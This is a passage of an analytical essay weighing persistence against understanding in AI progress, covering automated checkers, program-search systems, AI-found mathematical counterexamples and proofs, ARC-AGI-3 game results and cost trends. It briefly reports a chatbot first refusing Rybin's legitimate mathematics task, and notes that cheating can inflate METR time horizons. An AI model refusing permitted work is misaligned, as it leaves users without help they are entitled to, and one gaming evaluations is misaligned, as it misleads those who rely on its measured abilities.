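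### Better checkers and more checkable work

Supporters of persistence can reply that these limits are not permanent, because checkers are improving and people can reshape more of their work so that a program can check it, as Stancil suggests. Sunkaraneni and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that checkers are improving, since their system achieved most of the possible gain on software repair without seeing the final tests. Access to the repository also improved selection for Qwen, and giving a checker more information is often easier than building a better model.

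Combining many imperfect checkers can help too. Iyengar examined Weaver, a method that merges the scores of several judges and other models. The answer with the highest Weaver score was correct 86% to 93% of the time on the competition mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for answers selected by individual judges. But on the science questions it was correct only about 43% of the time, worse than with a single judge call. A company that buys a better checker therefore has to test it on its own kind of work.

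Even research may become easier to check. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations found many of the flaws that human experts found, although they listed the serious ones among many minor ones. If such reviews are accurate, developers could use them to train better research agents. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. Testing the reviewers would also require good papers.

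In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology), two of the same researchers expect quick progress wherever success is easy to verify, such as in making AI systems more efficient. They expect the work that is harder to verify to limit overall progress. If checkable work takes up half of a project's time and agents do it a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over half as long as before.

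Harder tasks also need better checkers. If *p* falls by a factor of ten, *f* must fall by about the same factor to keep passing answers equally trustworthy. When a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, the checker must pass only about one in 19,000 wrong answers for a passing answer to have a 95% chance of being right. A formal proof checker can meet that standard, but the judges that accepted half of the wrong mathematics answers fall far short of it.

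## Whether AI's mathematical discoveries came from search or from understanding

Mathematicians can test many answers with a short calculation or a formal proof checker, so persistent trial and error should work better in mathematics than almost anywhere else. AI systems have produced many new mathematical results since 2023, including some on famous problems. The results alone don't show whether the systems searched for the answers or understood the problems.

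For this comparison, a system counts as understanding a problem if it can rule out most candidate answers before testing them. Newell and Simon similarly tied intelligence to searching less. For each result, it therefore helps to know how many possible answers there were, how many the system tried, and who or what narrowed them down.

### Programs that improve programs

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2024), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented FunSearch, which searches for programs instead of searching for answers directly. One of its tasks was to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each direction, so that no three points lie on a line. (Lines that leave the grid on one side come back on the other.) In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, so there are 2<sup>6561</sup>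 possible sets. FunSearch looked for a short program that gives each point a priority. A fixed program then added points in that order and skipped any that would complete a line. The search worked like this:

1. The system kept a population of programs and their scores, divided into separate groups so that one early success couldn't take over.
2. It picked good programs from one group and asked a language model to write a better version.
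3. It ran the new program and scored it by the size of the resulting set.
4. It added working programs to the group and discarded the rest. From time to time it cleared the worst groups and restarted them with programs from the better ones.

FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues presented in 2025, takes the same approach but uses stronger models and can rewrite much longer programs. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires.

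FunSearch sampled on the order of a million programs from a fairly small model, and its developers saw no benefit from a larger one. AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of programs. Its results got worse when its developers restricted it to a small model, and also when every new program started from the original one instead of building on earlier successes. The two systems differ too much to show how many attempts a stronger model can replace, but AlphaEvolve clearly relied on more than the number of attempts.

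### Whether the evolution matters

AlphaEvolve has many parts, and its success doesn't show which of them are necessary. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) therefore compares systems of this kind with two very simple methods. One gives a language model the same prompt again and again and keeps the best program. The other works in rounds, showing the model a random selection of the earlier programs that ran without crashing and asking for new ones. Neither method favours higher-scoring programs during the search.

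AlphaEvolve is not open to outsiders, so the researchers used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system. They gave each method a $20 budget per problem, Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompt, which contained little expert knowledge. The table shows five of the nine problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Same prompt each time | Sampling in rounds |
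|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles packed into a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Spreading points so that the smallest triangle between them is large (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
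| Balls that can touch a ball of the same size in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sampling in rounds matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and repeating the same prompt did so on four. But on the problem with the touching balls, all three methods fell far short of AlphaEvolve, which probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge.

The formulation of the problem made a much bigger difference than the search method. AlphaEvolve had improved the bound in the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the three other methods reached the same value. After the researchers rewrote the problem to cover more functions and be easier to optimise, all three methods reached 0.3482 with the same $20, an improvement about twenty times as large. Hints also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found its best circle packing in all three runs when the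 prompt included expert advice, such as trying circles of different sizes, but in only one of three without it.

The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and $20 is not much for a search. However, Gideoni and colleagues got similar results in other areas. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten difficult optimisation tasks, with 50 programs each. They also cite later work in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

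This is good evidence that persistence doesn't need an elaborate search procedure, but every method used strong models, so it isn't evidence that a weak model would be enough. Much of the searching also took place inside the programs the models wrote. For example, a program for packing circles may try thousands of positions and adjust the most promising ones. But people decided which functions or arrangements the programs should search through, and for the uncertainty inequality that decision accounted for most of the improvement. As with the 14 settings in autoresearch, the search did well partly because someone who understood the problem had already narrowed it.

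### The Jacobian conjecture

A much more surprising result came in July 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. He had used Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released the month before.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one map turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*<sup>2</sup>, *y*), and another polynomial map undoes this by subtracting *y*<sup>2</sup> from the first number. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks the space around a point. If it isn't zero there, the map sends points very close to that point to different places.

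The conjecture is that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. A spiral ramp in a car park shows why this isn't obvious. A car on the ramp is never directly above another car a few metres away, but it can be directly above one on a different floor. If the conjecture is true, such a map can't behave like this ramp.

Alpöge's map turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into these three numbers:

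(1 + *xy*)<sup>3</sup>*z* + *y*<sup>2</sup>(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)<sup>2</sup>*z* + 3*xy*<sup>2</sup>(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*<sup>2</sup>*y* − *x*<sup>3</sup>*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. For the second point, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Readers can check the rest by hand, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case remains open.

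### How large a blind search would have been

Some mathematicians were not very impressed. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* reports that Andrew Blumberg said this was exactly what he would expect AI to be able to do. There are a lot of polynomials, he said, and checking them all is hard for people but not for machines.

A count by Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, makes it very unlikely that Claude checked every possible map. The map consists of three polynomials in three variables, with degree up to seven, which means that a term can multiply up to seven variables together. Each polynomial of degree seven can have 120 coefficients, for a total of 360. The Jacobian determinant can have degree 18 and therefore 1,330 coefficients. All of these except the constant term must be zero for the determinant to be constant,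 so the 360 coefficients have to satisfy 1,329 conditions. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3<sup>360</sup>, or about 10<sup>172</sup>, candidates. That search would also have missed Alpöge's map as he wrote it, because it has coefficients such as 3, 4 and 7.

The count is a little too high, because only one of the three formulas has degree seven. The others have degrees six and four (Gao, 2026, *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*). These degrees give 239 coefficients and 679 conditions. If each coefficient is −1, 0 or 1, there are still about 10<sup>114</sup> candidates. A computer that tested a trillion trillion candidates every second would need about 10<sup>90</sup> seconds to test them all.

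However, the map has a regularity that makes the problem much smaller. Multiplying *x* by some number *t*, while dividing *y* by *t* and *z* by *t*<sup>2</sup>, changes the three results only by the factors 1/*t*<sup>2</sup>, 1/*t* and *t*. Within the same degrees, only 20 of the 239 coefficients fit this pattern, and the 679 conditions shrink to 23, which leaves a fairly small set of equations to solve. Blumberg may well be right that machines are good at solving such equations, but something has to suggest the pattern first.

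Van den Essen, who had worked on the Jacobian Conjecture since 1985, wanted to know whether someone could have found the counterexample without AI. His paper *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) shows how a person might have done it. No formula in an invertible map can be a product of two simpler polynomials, so he started with one that is, *x* + *x*<sup>2</sup>*y* + *x*<sup>3</sup>*z*, which equals *x* times (1 + *xy* + *x*<sup>2</sup>*z*). Any two more formulas that made the determinant constant would then give a counterexample.

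Van den Essen then assumed that the two missing formulas contain *z* only to the first power. The determinant can then contain terms in *z*<sup>2</sup>, terms in *z* and terms without *z*, and he dealt with these in turn. Whenever the equations left him a choice, he took the simplest option. This left one unknown number, *λ*, which had to satisfy 9*λ*<sup>2</sup> + 12*λ* + 4 = 0, so *λ* = −2/3. The result was essentially Alpöge's map with the variables rescaled.

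This took a few pages of algebra and no large search. But van den Essen already had Alpöge's map, and a remark about the map's third formula pointed him to the right approach. Without it, he would have had little reason to think that this series of simple choices would lead to the example. Specialists who knew the same algebra had gone decades without finding it.

### An explanation after the fact

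*Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) recounts that a day later Andy Jiang posted a geometric explanation of why the example works, which he had also found using AI. Tao rewrote it in more elementary terms on his blog, What's new. A cubic polynomial with the roots 1, 2 and 3 can be factored into a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways, because any of the three roots can belong to the linear one. So a map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one sends three different pairs to the same cubic. If the linear polynomial's root is well apart from the other two, a small change can't swap it with either of them, so nearby pairs still give different cubics.

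The remaining difficulty is that such a pair has five coefficients, whereas the counterexample has only three variables. Tao adds two conditions to the pairs and shows that, with the right conditions, three ordinary coordinates are enough to describe the remaining pairs. He can verify this but has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it. He also used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations.

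These explanations led to further results. Within a day, a mathematician named Gallagher constructed an infinite family of counterexamples. Gao later found others in higher dimensions using David Speyer's explanation, which is based on the tangent lines of a curve, and Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs. One ugly but correct formula therefore gave people and other AI systems something to understand, which makes the counterexample more valuable than Blumberg suggests. But this doesn't show that Claude had the geometric picture when it found the formula.

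How Claude found the map is still unclear. According to Ramos and colleagues, Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the map. Van den Essen wrote in September that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, beyond his use of AI. Outsiders don't know how many attempts failed, what programs Claude ran or what Alpöge suggested. The count rules out a blind search through all polynomials of this size, but Claude could have tried thousands of patterns before one worked, or it could have chosen the right one early for good reasons.

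### Keeping on until it works

The human's role is clearer in the case of Dmitry Rybin, who did little more than tell ChatGPT to keep going. In the same month, he used GPT-5.6 Pro to find a counterexample to the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, which had been open for about thirty years. The conjecture applies, for example, to a company that sends shipments of different sizes from one warehouse through a road network. The company can often save money by splitting a shipment among several routes. The conjecture says that it can always turn such a plan into one that keeps every shipment whole and costs no more, as long as each road may carry extra goods up to the size of the largest shipment. Life.ru's *Математик из Нижнего Тагила опроверг с ChatGPT гипотезу 30-летней давности* (2026) reports that in Rybin's example the plan that splits shipments costs 58, while every permitted plan that keeps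 them whole costs at least 60.

Rambler's *Математик из Нижнего Тагила опроверг 30-летнюю гипотезу благодаря ChatGPT* reports that the model first refused the task, then produced the answer within a few hours. Rybin suspected a mistake, but the example was so short that he checked it by hand while watching a film with friends. At the time, nobody had formally verified the result or reviewed it for a journal.

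Rybin's case is the best evidence for persistence in mathematics, but the model still had to decide which networks to try, and it could run a great many small programs in a few hours. His messages may mainly have stopped it from giving up too early, in which case it could already solve the problem when he first asked. The case also became famous because it worked, and nobody knows how many people told a chatbot to make a breakthrough that month and got nothing.

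Sometimes a model needs evidence that an answer exists. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports that a user told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a small counterexample to a related conjecture might therefore exist. The model found one in four variables without further human help. After seeing that example, Claude Fable 5 found one in three variables. Neither model needed repeated encouragement from a person, but both started with information that mathematicians had lacked for decades.

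### A test that counts the failures

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős, from September 2026, comes closest to a controlled test. It gives each model up to $300 or 72 hours per problem on 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two, about 3%, while three other models solved none. Astra's rate is close to the 1% or 2% Tao had given for earlier systematic attempts, although the problem sets differ. Across all its attempts, which cost over $220,000, Astra reportedly solved five.

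A full run at $300 per problem costs at most $20,400, so roughly eleven times as much money produced two and a half times as many solutions, at an average of more than $44,000 each. More attempts clearly helped, which means at least some of the problems Astra failed at first were not blind spots. But 63 of the 68 remained unsolved. The difference between two solutions and none could also be luck, so the test is only weak evidence that Astra is better than the other models at this work.

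The results are consistent with easy wins. A list of open problems will include a few that are easier than they look, perhaps because few people tried them seriously or because a known method from another field applies. An AI system that goes through the whole list will find some of these. The Jacobian conjecture is harder to explain this way, because it was famous and specialists had worked on it for decades. But even a famous problem can have a short answer where nobody thought to look.

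### A proof too long to read

A counterexample may take a page, but a search for a proof of a deep theorem usually has to get a very long series of steps right. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is therefore a more demanding case. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had developed with an internal version of Claude. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Two organisations behind Lean and its main library certified it the next day. They checked the proof and confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as the library states it, since a proof can be free of errors and still prove the wrong theorem.

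Nobody could have found such a proof by producing complete proofs at random and checking them. But Lean can check each intermediate result, so a system can build on what it has already proved, as Hora built his watches from finished subassemblies. A person or the system still has to choose intermediate results that lead towards the theorem.

Alpöge says he directed the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his own grasp of some of the mathematics. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that the mathematician Steven Strogatz credited Alpöge's guidance. So a human made some of the choices. But if Alpöge's account is accurate, he can't have supplied all the ideas, and calling the rest mere trial and error explains very little unless someone can say how Claude chose what to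 try.

The proof also shows that people can have a correct answer without understanding it. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. In *Математика с ИИ ускорилась*, the columnist Леви (2026), citing *Science*, reports that Luke Sernau, another Anthropic researcher, has cut the code to 300,000 lines. More than 98% of the original lines were therefore unnecessary, which may mean that Claude took many detours, though better notation and automation can also shorten a proof. Contributors to Tao's blog are trying to turn the proof into a text people can read. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports that mathematicians also verified the Jacobian counterexample first and had to work out how to understand it afterwards.

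OpenAI's September 2026 claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow, raises the same question about who chose the route. OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars, which looks like persistence on a very large scale. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI had reached its answer by the same route he and Alpöge had been following, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Some people accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which OpenAI strongly denies. The result is much better evidence of understanding if the agents found the route themselves than if they had it from the start, in which case the use of 10,000 agents shows little about whether they could have found one.

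### What the logs could settle

AI companies could settle part of this question by publishing complete logs. For the Jacobian counterexample, a log would show when Claude first restricted itself to a small family of maps and whether it gave a reason. The result would be mostly due to persistence if Claude tried hundreds of unrelated families until one happened to work, but search would explain very little if it chose the family early and then solved the equations. The log would also show which ideas came from Alpöge and how each failure changed the next attempt.

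Logs of single successes would still omit the problems on which the same method failed, so companies would have to publish logs of the failures too. Even complete logs might not be enough, because a model's written reasoning may omit whatever made it prefer one idea to another. So researchers could also give the same problem to weaker and stronger models many times and compare how often each succeeds. For the Jacobian conjecture, they would have to use models trained before July 2026 and keep them off the internet, since newer models may remember the answer.

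## What unfamiliar games show about trial and error

Researchers can record every move in a computer game, including the failures that most accounts of AI's mathematical discoveries leave out. If the game is new to the player and comes without instructions, the record also shows how much the player had to try before working out the rules. Two players may both finish the game, even if one needed fifty moves to work out the rules and the other needed five thousand.

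### Skill and the experience it takes

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. Suppose two people with the same background become equally good at bridge, one after fifty evenings and the other after five hundred. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent.

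Chollet wants tests to control for knowledge and experience because a developer with unlimited amounts of either can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks without making it able to handle new ones. On this view, a skill that took a million attempts to learn is very weak evidence of intelligence.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence consists only of that. Supporters of persistence can object on more practical grounds that someone who wants a task finished may not care how many attempts it took. Chollet was defining intelligence rather than usefulness, so this doesn't refute him. But it does mean that a buyer shouldn't choose a system by its learning efficiency alone, at least when failed attempts are cheap.

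### A forgiving game

Failed attempts do very little harm in Pokémon. In the 2014 experiment Twitch Plays Pokémon, viewers of a live stream played the game together by typing commands into a chat. The commands often contradicted each other, but the crowd still finished the game in about 16 days. A player who loses a battle loses some money and goes back to a safe place, but the player's creatures keep the strength they have gained. Players can therefore retry almost endlessly, and even aimless fighting makes later battles easier.

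Language models can now finish Pokémon games too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed, a remake of one of the original games. Its harness, the software that connects a model to a game, gave it only what was on the screen. That is more impressive than the crowd's success, but still weak evidence of learning, because the web is full of Pokémon guides and the model probably knew much of the game before it started. The same model scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that it couldn't have read about.

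### A game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It contains 135 games, each with several levels. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use some of seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures, so players have to rely on basic ideas about objects, shapes and physics. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

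Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

The score compares how many actions an AI agent takes on each level with a human baseline, which is roughly the median for the people who completed that level. If the baseline is *h* and the agent takes *a* actions, a slower-than-human agent scores

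(*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level. An agent that needs fewer actions than the baseline can earn slightly more than 100%, up to a cap. In a game with five levels, level 1 counts for a fifteenth of the score, level 2 for two fifteenths, and so on. An agent's score for the game can't exceed the combined weight of the levels it completes. To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level.

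The table scores an invented game.

| Level | Weight | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 6.67% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3.33% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 30 | 120 | 6.25% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 4/15 | 40 | stopped at 200 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 5/15 | 50 | none | 0% | 0% |

The agent completed three of the five levels but scored only 11.25%. If it had used as many actions as humans did on those levels, it would have scored 40%, so its extra exploration on levels 2 and 3 reduced its score by over 70%. An agent that completes a level just before the cutoff scores 4% on that level.

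However, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the formula penalises only actions in the game, not internal computation. An agent that has worked out the rules can test thousands of plans in a simulation and play only the best one. ARC-AGI-3 therefore penalises search only when an agent hasn't yet learnt enough about the game to search in a simulation instead. This is a sensible way to score agents for work where wrong actions matter much more than extra computation, but it could badly underrate an agent in a game like Pokémon.

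### How far simple exploring goes

Trial and error had some success on Chollet's earlier tests. In each puzzle of ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations.

In the summer of 2025 the foundation held a contest with six early ARC-AGI-3 games, three of them hidden from the entrants. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% on the hidden games. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, so it wasted fewer moves on actions that did nothing. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, used a map of the states it had observed and scored 6.71%. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), more than 1,200 people played over 3,900 games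 during the preview and completed most of them.

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an agent that needed no training. It divides the picture into components and tries actions on the most conspicuous ones first. It records every state it has reached and every action it has tried in each, and takes the shortest known path to an action it hasn't tried. It completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six games and ranked third on the private leaderboard, well ahead of agents based on leading language models.

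Dividing the picture into objects leaves far fewer combinations of clicks to try. A player who can click on any of 4,096 cells has almost 17 million ways to make two clicks in a row. If the picture contains 20 objects and only the choice of object matters, there are 400. The agent's designers had therefore supplied very useful understanding, much like the people who picked the 14 settings in autoresearch. With that help, a program that understood nothing about a game could complete more than half its levels, which is good evidence for persistence if the user cares only about finishing.

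The full benchmark makes such exploring much harder. The foundation's threshold was that a random player should complete a level at most once in 10,000 tries, though it tolerated some lucky wins on the opening levels. Random trying fails on ARC-AGI-3 partly because the designers rejected games where it worked. They had good reasons, but we can't infer from random agents' low scores on this benchmark how often random trying would work elsewhere.

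### Three ways to misunderstand a game

Language models also did very badly at first. The best at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. To find out why, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%). Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common errors.

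The most common failure was noticing what an action did without understanding what it was for. In one game, Opus saw by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never worked out that it had to turn the container and then dip it to recreate the target pattern.

The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and wasted moves on the wrong tests. Broad knowledge did harm here, so the transfer that supporters of general intelligence cite does not always help.

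Finally, a model could complete a level of a game without learning how the game worked. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions using the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept using that theory and never recovered. This is a problem for the case for persistence because, although the check on the first level was accurate, an agent loop that keeps whatever passed would also have kept the wrong theory.

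When the two models failed, Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often generated the right idea but kept switching to others. An instruction to keep trying would probably not have helped either model much, because Opus needed a reason to reconsider its theory and GPT-5.5 needed to stick with one and test it.

ARC Prize had coding agents do the first round of this analysis and then checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's explanations came from separate runs in which it was prompted to describe its thinking, so they may not match what happened in the scored games. Some of the errors may instead have occurred because the models couldn't remember what they had worked out.

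### What the model remembers

In July 2026 OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at these games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew beyond 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised older material. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

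Huntley's Ralph loop also discards a model's reasoning, but it keeps the progress in files. In an unfamiliar game, the most important thing an agent produces is its understanding of the rules. If the agent doesn't write that down, it has to work the rules out again before each move.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that people build for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies might make comparisons unfair, but found this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported."

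An earlier experiment shows why he draws the line there. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model run Python code to search its own history of moves. On a variant of one public game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the score stayed at 0%. Changing the software around a model can therefore remove an apparent weakness, but even a large gain on one game may not carry over to another.

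### From half a percent to a hundred

Scores on the official harness rose quickly over the following months. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, though with a new prompt that invited the model to carry notes forward. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for Opus 5 on 24 July. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which researchers had not seen a model do before.

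OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's context management, which keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises long conversations. The table shows scores for four levels of reasoning effort, with total costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

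| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The headline of TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far. The article stresses that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. But nobody put knowledge of the games into the adapter, and similar settings had taken GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the ones behind Astra's scores. The adapter let Astra use an ability that Sol didn't have to the same degree.

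The 62.7% is also a valid result, but it measures something slightly different, because an agent in the Standard harness has to learn the game and also decide which of its discoveries to write down. This figure is useful for judging how well Astra copes with poor memory, while the other is more relevant to a customer who will use OpenAI's own software.

At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so its high score didn't come from trying more moves. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. It still finds this with brute-force methods, but the leading models now tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

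Some of the trial and error may have moved to where the score doesn't count it. In a separate test that allowed Astra to run code, it wrote search algorithms and planners for individual games, including one program to find a path through a maze and another to predict guards' movements. The search was useful only because Astra had modelled the rules correctly, so it depended on understanding as well as persistence. Small models can also use this approach. The first ARC Prize (2026) milestone award for ARC-AGI-3 went to a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python.

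An AI system can save actions and still cost more than human testers. Astra's 99.9% result cost about $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### What the scores leave out

By November, several models were at or near the maximum score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Given Astra's two results, differences of one or two points between companies mean little unless the harnesses are equally good.

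These scores show that AI systems can learn unfamiliar games with no more moves than people need. Whether they meet Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence is less clear, because the scoring formula counts experience in the game but not experience in training. A person who had practised on a million similar puzzles would need fewer moves too. The foundation believes that similar practice helped models on its earlier tests. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the correct colours for the numbers in ARC puzzles although its prompt never mentioned colours. A developer could also train a model on games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. The private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes this harder, but people outside the companies can't easily check how much related practice a model has had.

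ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of the work people want general intelligence for.

Weaker models haven't caught up either. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. It might complete many more levels if it could use a hundred times as many actions as a person, as the crowd did with Pokémon. The benchmark can't test this because an agent has to stop after using five times as many actions as a person. Someone who cares only about whether the agent finishes would need a test that lets it continue.

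## Whether progress has come from better models or from more spending per task

GPT-6 Astra's best result on ARC-AGI-3 cost about nineteen times as much per game as a human tester earned for completing one. If much of AI's recent progress came from spending like this, cost will limit how far AI can improve and how many people can use it. That limit matters much less if models have become better at the same cost.

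The answer also affects the case for persistence, because some of the money spent on longer reasoning pays for trial and error within a single attempt.

### The trend behind many forecasts

Many forecasts extrapolate METR's time horizons. In its January 2026 table, METR listed 50% time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. At the slower rate it would grow nearly fourfold in a year, and at the faster rate about seventeenfold.

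These figures come mainly from software tasks, and METR had to estimate how long people would take on many of the longest ones. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and cheating can change a model's horizon by a large factor.

METR also tries to find the best a model can do at any price, so it keeps an agent running until its results stop improving. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord worries that this hides how the progress came about. Over seven years, models grew about 4,000 times larger and came to produce about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Without efficiency gains, the computation per task would have grown 400 million times. Researchers found massive efficiencies, but Ord thinks it plausible that the cost of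 the best performance still grew exponentially. He fears that the trend is turning into "the Formula 1 of AI performance", which shows what is possible but little about what is practical.

### How much longer reasoning contributes

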